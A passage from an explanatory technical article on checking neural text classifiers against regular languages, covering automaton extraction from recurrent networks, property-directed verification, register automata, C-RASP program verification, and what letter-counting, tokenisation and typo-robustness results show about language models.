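| ab | no | yes | 1 |
| aaa | yes | yes | 2 |
| aab | yes | yes | 2 |

The three distinct rows give three states, and the table shows which state each letter leads to. L\* proposes the correct automaton on its second attempt, after membership queries on only 11 different strings. If the language is regular and every answer is right, L\* finishes with the smallest correct automaton.

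*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) uses a trained recurrent network to answer the queries. Membership queries are easy because the network can label any string, but equivalence queries are hard because no practical method compares a network with an automaton on all strings.

They instead use a second automaton built from the network's hidden states. They divide the space of state vectors into regions, treat each region as one state and take its transitions from a single sample vector. They then explore this automaton alongside the one L\* proposes. Any string that the network and L\*'s automaton label differently is a counterexample.

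A subtler conflict arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the proposed automaton. There must then be a suffix that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other, and the network labels both strings with that suffix added. If the automaton is wrong about either extended string, that string is a counterexample. Otherwise, the network also treats the two strings differently, so the region is too large and has to be split. After a coarse first division, each split adds just one region. An older method fixed the regions in advance by cutting every coordinate in half, which gave 2^50 regions for the smallest networks in the comparison. After 1,000 seconds, it had produced only incomplete automata, often with more than 60,000 states.

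Every counterexample from this procedure is genuine, because the network has labelled it. A confirmation is less reliable, since the two automata may agree but both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues report one such case, in which the procedure accepted a two-state automaton for an LSTM trained on a five-state language. But for 36 of 54 networks trained on random regular languages, the procedure extracted an automaton for exactly the language of the training data.

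### Errors behind perfect test scores

The procedure also exposed errors in networks that looked perfect. In one language, which Weiss and colleagues call counting, strings contain lower-case letters and the digits 1 to 5. Every digit must occur, in ascending order, as in "a1b2c345", and digits may be repeated. An automaton needs seven states, six for the highest digit reached so far (none, or 1 to 5) and one for strings that have broken the order. An LSTM trained on 20,000 strings reached 100% accuracy on them and on 2,000 test strings.

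L\* proposed the correct automaton after 9.5 seconds, but the network had not learned the language. After another 85 seconds, the search found that the network accepts "aca11", which contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5. Stopping at the correct automaton would have missed this error. By the end of the 400 seconds allowed, the search had also found "blw11", "drxr11", "elrs11" and "pgl11", and the automaton had grown to 118 states. The network correctly rejected other counterexamples, such as "dnm11", which were errors only in the proposals of L\*.

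These errors are far from any change of label. The only five-character string in the language is "12345", which differs from "aca11" in all five positions, so the exact radius of "aca11" is 4. A test set made of pairs on either side of a label change, like those in MLRegTest, could not have contained "aca11". Weiss and colleagues made rejected training strings by slightly altering accepted ones for languages that random strings rarely belong to, which probably include this one. The network may therefore have seen few short strings with hardly any digits.

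A second LSTM learned to recognise simple email addresses, again with 100% accuracy in training and testing. The search soon found that the network accepts "25.net" and "2hs.net", neither of which has an "@". Random testing found no error in 400 seconds.

For the email network, however, the procedure never produced a useful automaton. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. L\* does not tolerate noise, so every quirk of a network adds states. The procedure can also fail on a network that makes no errors. No finite automaton recognises "more a's than b's", so the proposals for a perfect network on that task would keep growing forever. Weiss and colleagues saw this pattern with balanced parentheses, where each proposal was correct up to some depth of nesting and each new counterexample raised the depth.

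### The correct automaton as judge

When the correct automaton is available, a tester can use it to judge the network's answers without learning another automaton. Wang and colleagues did this for long strings, using three of Tomita's languages and five kinds of recurrent network trained on short strings. They drew strings of length 200 that the network labelled correctly, then checked its answers on every string within edit distance 1 that had the same true label. The original string failed if the network mislabelled any of these neighbours. They left out Tomita's other four languages because almost any edit to an accepted string makes it a rejected one, leaving little to test.

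In nearly every combination of network, language and label, between 96% and 100% of the strings passed. The exception was the simple recurrent network on a language in which an odd run of 1s must be followed by an even run of 0s, where only 4% of the accepted strings passed but all of the rejected strings did.

A network can score 4% and still classify most of the altered strings correctly. If 100 variants of each string keep its label and the network errs on each independently with a probability of 3.2%, it will misclassify at least one variant for about 96% of the strings. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's inability to generalise to long strings. The altered strings are about as long as the originals, so length may well matter more here than the edits do.

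The test found no errors for two kinds of network. It covered 30 batches of 100 accepted strings for each language. If those 3,000 strings were independent draws, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such strings would fail, because a higher failure rate would have produced at least one error with a probability of at least 95%. This conclusion applies only to random strings of length 200.

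Wang and colleagues also propose checking a network against an automaton extracted from it when the correct automaton is unknown. Their results suggest caution, because after they flipped four labels in the training data, one extracted automaton agreed with its network on only 40% of the test strings, though most still matched closely.

### Property-directed verification

Extracting an accurate automaton takes a long time, and much of that effort may have nothing to do with the property in question. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020), in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, check the property at every stage of learning instead. The user supplies a specification, an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. The learned automaton is a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network during the analysis. The procedure repeats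 these steps:

1. L\* proposes a surrogate, using membership queries to the network.
2. An exact comparison looks for a string that the surrogate accepts and the specification rejects.
3. If there is one, the network labels it. If the network accepts it too, the procedure stops and reports an error. If the network rejects it, the surrogate was wrong, and L\* uses the string to correct it.
4. If there is none, the procedure draws random strings and looks for one that the network accepts and the surrogate rejects. Such a string goes back to L\*. If none turns up, the procedure reports that the property holds.

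This check finds only strings that the network wrongly accepts. Swapping "accept" and "reject" in both the network and the specification finds strings that it wrongly rejects. A classifier that checks for "at least three a's" when the task is "at least two" would pass the first check and fail the second, so testing for full agreement requires both checks.

A reported error is conclusive because anyone can confirm it by running the network and the specification on that one string. The result does not depend on the surrogate's quality or on which random strings were drawn. If the check passes, step 2 has proved that the specification allows every string the surrogate accepts, at any length, but step 4 has provided only statistical evidence that the surrogate accepts every string the network does.

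The guarantee is therefore "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − γ, the strings that the network wrongly accepts have a total probability below ε. If their total probability were ε or more, N random strings would all miss them with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^N, which is no more than e^{−εN}. One test would thus need ln(1/γ)/ε strings. The procedure may repeat the test many times, so Khmelnitsky and colleagues use

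N = (1/ε)·(ln(1/γ) + (n + 1)·ln 2)

where n is the number of earlier tests. This limits the risk in the first test to γ/2, in the second to γ/4 and so on, which adds up to no more than γ. With their setting of 0.0005 for both ε and γ, the first test takes about 16,600 strings and each later one about 1,400 more than the last.

The probability here is over strings drawn by adding random letters and stopping with a fixed probability at each step. With 26 letters and a 1/7 chance of stopping, the average length is six, and the 151 strings within one substitution of "banana" have a total probability of less than 3 in 100 million. A network could be wrong on all of them and still meet the guarantee, so passing the check cannot replace a certificate for a given string.

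Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared their procedure with two alternatives on 30 LSTMs, each trained on a random automaton, and 138 specifications. Each run had a ten-minute limit.

| Method | Specifications with an error found | Average time | Average length of error | Average membership queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction first, then comparison | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
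| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Random testing found the most errors, using ten times as many queries as the property-directed procedure. In at least 13 cases, then, the property was false and the property-directed procedure did not discover it. Its 138 runs averaged 21 seconds, so at most four can have used the full ten minutes, and at least nine of the 13 must have ended in a pass. This does not contradict the guarantee, which permits rare errors.

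The procedure is fast and finds short counterexamples, which are easier to learn from. One network wrongly accepted "abcee". In the surrogate, "abce" followed a loop, which suggested that repeating it would produce more errors. The network did accept every string made of 1 to 100 repetitions of "abce" followed by an "e". Of the 109 errors, 81 extended in this way to more than 20 longer strings. A ball around "abcee" contains only five-letter strings, so checking it would not find these longer errors.

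The same procedure found errors in seven networks trained to recognise chains of contact between people, as a contact-tracing app might. The networks had an average test accuracy of 99%, but for each one the procedure took about a second or less to find a case where the network accepted two people who had never met as a chain. The training chains had between 5 and 15 people, so these errors, like "aca11", may lie outside what the networks had seen.

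### Exact checks on register automata

Ordinary automata have a fixed alphabet and cannot compare one number in a sequence with another. A register automaton can, because it stores a few earlier values and compares later ones with them. One register is enough to check that a sequence keeps rising. Hong and colleagues (2025, since revised) learn register automata from LSTMs and transformers and check how stable the answers are when the sequence changes.

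The exact check finds the smallest change to an input sequence that alters the register automaton's answer. It works for several distances, including Hamming and edit distance, and runs in polynomial time if the number of registers is fixed. The network then labels the altered sequence. If the network's answer also changes, the network is not robust at that input. If it doesn't, the altered sequence helps correct the automaton, which serves as the network's surrogate.

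The benchmarks include two letter-counting languages, with a and b represented by two numbers. Strings in both languages start with "a". In the first, they contain an even number of each letter, and in the second, the difference between the two counts is a multiple of three. Both kinds of network scored 100% on balanced test sets for both languages. The verdicts for a single change were as follows.

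| Language | Network | One substitution | One edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers of a's and b's | LSTM | not robust | not robust |
| Even numbers of a's and b's | transformer | not robust | undecided |
| Difference a multiple of three | LSTM | not robust | not robust |
| Difference a multiple of three | transformer | undecided | not robust |

Six of the eight verdicts are "not robust", but none is evidence of a fault. Replacing an "a" with a "b" takes a string out of either language, because it changes whether each count is even and changes the difference between the counts by two, which is not a multiple of three. Replacing a letter with a number also takes the string out of the language. Every string in either language therefore has an exact radius of 0, and a perfect classifier would receive the same verdict.

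Across all 19 benchmarks and both kinds of network, 35 of the 38 verdicts for one substitution were "not robust", two were "robust" and one was undecided. The two "robust" verdicts are more puzzling. Both concern the language of strings with an odd number of a's followed by an even number of b's. Changing the last letter of such a string always takes it out of the language, so a network that classified these strings and their variants correctly could not be robust on them. Perhaps few of the sampled strings belonged to the language, or the surrogate wrongly accepted their variants.

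A "robust" verdict is again only statistical. Each round draws 600 random sequences and allows the surrogate and the network to disagree on up to 30 of them. An accepted surrogate agrees with the network on at least 90% of sequences from the same source, with a 5% risk of error. Hong and colleagues note that the risks of successive rounds add up. Their experiments allowed ten rounds at 5% each, which leaves a confidence of at most 50%. Running each round at a 0.5% risk would limit the total risk to 5% and require about 460 more samples per round.

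The exact check covers only the surrogate, and the network often behaved differently. Across all five distances tested, the procedure discarded 1,837 altered sequences that changed the surrogate's answer but not the network's.

### Programs that count like transformers

Finite automata are an awkward surrogate for transformers, which compare counts easily but have trouble with parity. C-RASP, a small programming language closely related to the counting logic of Yang and Chiang, fits them better. Its basic operation, written #(…), counts the positions up to the current one at which a condition holds. Two rules are enough for "at least two a's":

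C := #(a)

D := 2 ≤ C

On "banana", C takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. The program accepts the string because D, its last rule, is true at the last character. C-RASP needs only the rule #(b) < #(a) to express "more a's than b's", which no finite automaton recognises, but it cannot express parity, which an automaton can recognise with two states. Researchers have conjectured that C-RASP can express every language that transformers can learn from short strings and still recognise in longer ones.

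Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, present the first automatic method for verifying C-RASP programs. They translate them into Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. A count becomes a running total:

N = if the letter is "a" then 1 else 0

C = N → pre(C) + N

The left side of the arrow gives the value at the first position, the right side gives the rule for all later positions, and pre(C) is the previous value of C. Because streams are infinite, the translation follows each finite string with an end marker and then an endlessly repeated filler symbol. To check that one program accepts only strings that another accepts, the translated program compares their results at the end marker.

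The model checker Kind 2 then tries to prove that the comparison never fails. Suppose the first program accepts strings with exactly two a's and the second accepts strings with at least two. Each program keeps its own count. The counts are equal at the first character, and if they are equal at one character, they are equal at the next. So whenever the first count is 2, the second is at least 2. This induction covers strings of every length and leaves no probability of error.

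Jiang and colleagues also learn C-RASP programs from labelled strings by making random changes and mostly keeping those that help. They use the verifier to find smaller equivalent programs and to learn programs that must satisfy part of a specification. Learning and verification together took at most 300 seconds for each benchmark, whereas they note that training a transformer on some of the same languages can take several hours. However, verifying a program learned from examples does not verify a transformer. Existing translations into C-RASP work only for a class of idealised transformers, so the link between a trained transformer and such a program would again have to come from testing.

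### Finite balls and unlimited lengths

Enumeration can answer any question about a substitution ball, given enough time, but some questions about strings of all lengths are undecidable. Bollig proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a recurrent network accepts at least one string. Jiang and colleagues cite corresponding results for transformers and C-RASP.

For C-RASP, the reason comes from machines with two counters, which can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it or test whether it is zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide for all of them whether they eventually halt. If each letter of an alphabet stands for one instruction, a string is a claimed record of a run.

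A C-RASP program can check such a record. It looks one position back, which the version of Jiang and colleagues allows, to check that each instruction may follow the one before. It compares counts to check that subtractions never outnumber additions and that the two are equal wherever the record marks a counter as zero. The program accepts if it has counted no violations and the machine has halted. It therefore accepts some string exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a C-RASP program accepts anything would solve the halting problem. This means that Kind 2, like any other sound tool, must fail to reach a verdict on some programs.

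These proofs assume numbers of unlimited size or precision, which real computers do not have. A recurrent network whose state consists of 100 numbers of 32 bits each can be in at most 2^3200 states, so strictly speaking it is a finite automaton. The search through pairs of states would determine whether it agrees with the correct automaton on every string, but could never finish in practice. A transformer's working memory grows with the length of the string, so the same argument does not apply to it directly.

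## What regular-language results show about real text

Proving that a network counts a's correctly doesn't by itself justify trusting a spam filter, but many researchers hope that results on regular languages will carry over to other data. Van der Poel and colleagues think that good results on data from a known process build confidence in the same learning system when the process is unknown. Others claim less. For example, *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) describes its benchmark as a controlled stress test that doesn't represent how people really ask counting questions.

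Van der Poel and colleagues have test scores in mind. The corresponding argument for proofs starts from a verifier that has certified a network on a task defined by a regular expression, and concludes that networks of the same kind are trustworthy on text. It needs five premises:

1. Real text has a rule that gives the correct label for every string.
2. The patterns that decide those labels resemble regular ones.
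3. The strings have comparable lengths and alphabets.
4. The network that reads text has the same architecture.
5. The verifier's bounds stay tight on networks as large as text requires.

Even if all five are true, the network that classifies text has different weights from the one that counts letters. A proof about the letter-counting network is therefore only evidence about the text classifier, and its value depends on the claim it is used to support.

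| Claim | Premises needed | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier is sound and precise | same architecture, tight bounds | exhaustive search of small balls, planted counterexamples |
| The architecture can learn such patterns | similar patterns, lengths and alphabets | results over many languages, lengths and training runs |
| A deployed classifier is robust | all five | a certificate for that classifier, tests on misspelt text, readers' judgements of altered texts |

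If a verifier produces a false proof on a letter-counting task, the verifier is unsound, whether or not the task resembles real text. A deployed classifier with its own robustness certificate doesn't need an argument that results transfer from regular languages to real text, so that argument matters mostly for networks that are too large to verify.

### Labels and patterns in real text

Many text datasets have no clear labelling rule. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) tested 41 freely downloadable language models as intent classifiers, which sort users' requests into a fixed list of purposes. On a dataset of voice commands with 60 intents, the most common mistake for 21 models was labelling a "play music" request as "music query". The models differed widely in size and design, so Ganesh and colleagues suspect that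 the two labels are ambiguous.

People also disagree about whether an altered sentence keeps its original label. Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 such sentences, and the annotators' agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call below satisfactory. They attribute this partly to the chatbot dataset, where it was often unclear whether a sentence was still a way of asking if the listener was human.

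A task with a rule is useful because errors on it are unambiguous. A network that counts only one "a" in "panda" is wrong, whereas an apparent error on a film review may come from a wrong label. How far a failure on such a simple task carries over to real text depends on whether the text requires the same ability. Small transformers do badly on parity, but classifying a review doesn't require knowing whether a letter appears an even number of times, so this is a poor reason to distrust a transformer on reviews. It would be more worrying if a network lost information about the first letter of a string by the end, because a "not" early in a sentence can reverse its meaning.

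The premise about regular patterns is trivially true in one sense. There are finitely many texts of up to 1,014 characters, and every finite set of strings is regular, so for any labelling of these texts, some automaton reproduces it. That automaton might need more states than any computer could store, so the important question is whether a small one closely approximates the labelling.

In a small test from *GLARE* (2026), a system that turns users' questions into database queries, hand-written regular expressions gave the expected result for 48.7% of misspelt questions, compared with 79.6% for a fine-tuned version of Gemma 2, a language model from Google. Much of this gap may be because these particular expressions required exact spelling. An automaton can easily accept every string within one edit of "bedroom", including "bedrrom". Synonyms are harder to handle because somebody has to think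 of each one in advance.

Some parts of the task resemble small regular languages. For example, an automaton that reads whole words needs only three states to check whether "not" occurs before "good". Van der Poel and colleagues chose their classes of languages partly for their relevance to linguistics, so a designer can test an architecture on the class that matches a particular pattern. Success would show that the architecture can learn the pattern, but a trained sentiment classifier with that architecture may still rely on something else.

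### Length, and how well language models count

MLRegTest uses alphabets of up to 64 letters, close in size to the 70-character alphabet of Zhang, Zhao and LeCun's network. But MLRegTest's strings have at most 50 letters, while the network reads 1,014 characters. Recent tests of language models show that results can change a lot with length.

In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the items in sequences such as "a, a, a". A typical model almost always counted correctly up to some length, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. The median limit was 50 items. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 reached 317, and the best model reached 627. Replacing the comma with a section sign lowered one model's limit from 89 to 19. Letting models reason before answering typically used 224 times as many tokens but did not change the median limit.

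Locating the limits required a controlled test like this one. A designer can meet the objection about length by using longer strings, but this makes verification harder. At δ = 1, "banana" has 150 variants, while a text of 1,014 characters over an alphabet of 70 has 69,966.

Counting the letters in a single word is a shorter task, but in 2024 many language models became notorious for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of that generation got letter counts wrong about half the time. *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024) found that most models failed on words in which a letter occurs more than twice.

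Later results are better but uneven. In *CharBench*, Uzan and Pinter (2025) measured an average accuracy of 77.3% for seven models from 2023 and 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o best at 89.5%. By November 2025, leading models answered the "strawberry" question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini failing on slight variations, such as misspelt or made-up words. The paper shows these failures in a few selected screenshots, which give no error rate. It also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models on the "strawberry" question itself. If so, a correct answer to that question shows little about whether a model can count letters.

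Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models scored close to the chance level of 33%, and that the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1". A model that does this would score much better on a test in which most of the letters asked about occur once. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with its own first counting test, in which long words tended to have high counts. Word length alone predicted the right answer 43.9% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer was right 31.1% of the time.

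*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on several character-level tasks. Some models were almost perfect at deciding whether a string contains a given letter, which is a regular-language task (for "a", the language "at least one a"). DeepSeek-R1-32B, for example, scored 99.4%. Qwen3.5-27B gave the correct length of a string 95.8% of the time. But on the edit distance between two strings, GPT-OSS-20B scored 89.0% and no other model scored above 43.0%. Success on one task was a poor guide to success on another, even though all the tasks have exact rules and short inputs.

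None of these scores is a certificate. A correct answer about "strawberry" covers only one string and one wording of the question. Even a model that counts reliably to 300 may make occasional mistakes well below that. In 284 of Dai and Fan's 296 measurements, the first wrong answer was an isolated slip rather than the start of the collapse. Someone could establish the agreement property for "banana" at δ = 1 by fixing the wording, asking the model about all 151 strings and checking every answer, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same input. A language model can also write and run a short program to count the letters, but then whether the answer is correct depends on the program.

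### What a tokeniser does to the budget

These language models take tokens as input, not characters, so a budget on character substitutions does not directly limit how much the network's input changes. A tokeniser splits text into pieces from a fixed list. Suppose the list contains "banana", "ban", "ana", "na" and every individual letter, and the tokeniser always takes the longest piece that fits.

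| String | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| banana | banana | 1 |
| bandna | ban, d, na | 3 |
| benana | b, e, na, na | 4 |

The word "banana" is one token. Of the 150 strings that are one substitution away from it, 50 have three tokens and 100 have four, so a verifier that kept the number of tokens fixed would cover only "banana" itself.

Real tokenisers have the same effect. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) gives the example of "development", a single token that becomes "de", "vel", "p" and "oment" when two letters are swapped to make "develpoment". In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues replaced one character with a neighbouring key in 10% of the words in a set of maths problems. This left the number of characters unchanged but raised the average number of tokens from 59 to 62. According to *TokSuite* (2025), tokenisers that keep whole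 words together tend to be more vulnerable, because one typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces.

So a proof that covers one replaced token may not cover one replaced letter. A verifier could use a separate proof for each number of tokens, and in the example, three proofs would cover every variant of "banana" at δ = 1. But token sequences of the same length can differ so much that a region containing them all might be too large for a proof to succeed. Random masking avoids this problem because it hides characters before tokenisation. Models that read characters or bytes directly, such as CANINE and ByT5, also avoid it. Larni and colleagues describe these models as more robust on character-level tasks but not widely deployed.

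A network that reads single characters therefore does not share an architecture with the token-reading language model it stands in for. Training a transformer with an ordinary tokeniser on a regular language would remove one difference, but random strings may still be easier for such a model than words. In Larni and colleagues' tests, English words averaged 3.2 characters per token and random strings of the same lengths averaged 1.9. Accuracy differed significantly between the two in 25 of 197 comparisons, and it was higher on random strings in 23 of those.

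Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokenisation, since shorter tokens hide fewer characters. Some of their evidence could instead be explained by word length. Without reasoning, accuracy on the length of English words fell from 97.7% for words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more, but words with more tokens are usually longer too. In Uzan and Pinter's letter-counting test, correctness barely correlated with the number of tokens (−0.05) and correlated more strongly with word length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31). The comparison with random strings is more convincing because it keeps length the same. If Larni and colleagues are right, a benchmark of random strings could overstate how well a language model handles characters in real words.

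### Bounds on larger networks

The text classifiers with deterministic certificates are small. Huang and colleagues used a single convolutional layer, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used between one and four, and ARC-Tran's prototype has one layer of attention. If each layer doubled the width of the bounds unnecessarily, two layers would make them 4 times as wide as necessary, and 24 layers almost 17 million times. Training a network to have tight bounds reduces this widening at each layer, but usually makes the network somewhat less accurate. Tight bounds on a small letter-counting network are therefore weak evidence that bounds on a large transformer would be tight.

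The strongest reply is that letter counting can isolate a verifier's weakness. A researcher can keep the task and the strings fixed, add one layer at a time and measure exhaustive accuracy at each depth. If the gap between exhaustive and verified accuracy grows, the bounds are the cause. Interval bounds already failed on the counting network with two ReLUs. A method that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a network with thousands of ReLUs that partly cancel one another.

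### Misspelt input in practice

For a deployed classifier, tests on misspelt text are more relevant than any result on letter counting. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 18 open models with MulTypo, a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. The models were fairly robust at classifying whether one sentence follows from another. The Qwen models' accuracy on this task barely changed at a typo rate of 10% of words. Mathematical problems were harder, and the same models' accuracy on them fell from about 40% to about 27% at a typo rate of 70%.

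Zhu and colleagues found larger losses when they gave models four tests of reading comprehension, common sense and mathematics, again with one wrong character in 10% of the words.

| Model | Clean text | Neighbouring-key typos |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9% | 73.2% |

Typos reduced Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy less on yes/no questions about a passage (from 87.8% to 80.3%) than on mathematics (from 84.5% to 70.6%). Zhu and colleagues found that most of the failures in mathematics involved numbers. These losses are harder to interpret because a typo that turns "50" into "60" also changes the right answer. Zhao and colleagues avoided putting typos in numbers for this reason.

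*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) comes closest to testing a classifier in everyday use. It tested Jev 1.13, a decision model available through an online interface, on voice commands, and found that typing errors lowered accuracy by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points on average. However, this was enough to defeat a common safeguard, a confidence threshold set for each system so that answers above it would be right 95% of the time. Every system met this target on clean commands and missed it on noisy ones. In another system, Laya, a search for damaging typos also found commands whose label changed after a single typo.

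High accuracy on clean text doesn't guarantee robustness to typos. Of the models Ganesh and colleagues tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the best overall accuracy, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost the least accuracy to typos. All these tests except the search on Laya used random typos, so they overestimate how often a model would withstand every typo of the same kind.

### How many changes a reader tolerates

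The budget for the invariance property should be small enough that the changes don't alter the label a reader would give. Readers can understand text with many misplaced letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people could read words with rearranged inner letters, though with some difficulty. *Word Form Matters* (2025) adds the condition that the first and last letters stay in place. The phrase "you can sitll raed it wouthit porbelm", from *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, differs from the correct spelling at 13 of its 31 letters.

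Evidence from scrambled words doesn't justify a budget of 13 substitutions, because scrambling keeps all the letters of a word, while substitution removes some of them. Even two substitutions can change the meaning, as when "form" becomes "from", so the number of changed letters is a poor guide to whether the meaning survives.

Human judgements of altered text offer some guidance, but none of the following studies establishes a largest safe δ. Casadio and colleagues' two annotators thought that about 88% and 85% of the altered sentences kept their label. But 190 of the 290 pairs they judged had changed words or entirely new wording, and only 20 had a replaced character. The study did not compare different numbers of changed characters.

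Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of corruption and asked people whether the typos looked natural, but did not ask whether the meaning survived. People judged an average of 10 out of 15 English sentences natural when MulTypo used the keyboard layout to generate typos, and 4.8 out of 15 when a simpler program ignored the layout. This supports limiting replacements to typos people are likely to make. Zhu and colleagues call their typos transparent to human readers but report no test of this.

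Having readers check a random sample of variants is a weak way to justify a budget. If 300 random variants of "The film is not worth seeing" all kept their label, we could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of the variants change it. Five of the 575 variants with one wrong letter could still change the label.

With a small table of replacements, a short text has few enough variants to read them all. The table shows how many variants this sentence has.

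| Budget | One neighbouring key per letter | Any of the other 25 letters |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 | 23 | 575 |
| δ = 2 | 276 | 158,700 |
| δ = 3 | 2,047 | about 27.8 million |

A person could read all 276 variants for δ = 2 in an afternoon and lower the budget or remove a replacement if any variant changed the label. Repeating this for a sample of texts would show how often a proposed budget is too large, but it would not prove the budget safe for other texts. For larger sets of variants, a program could pick out those containing only dictionary words, which are the most likely to change the meaning without looking like typos.
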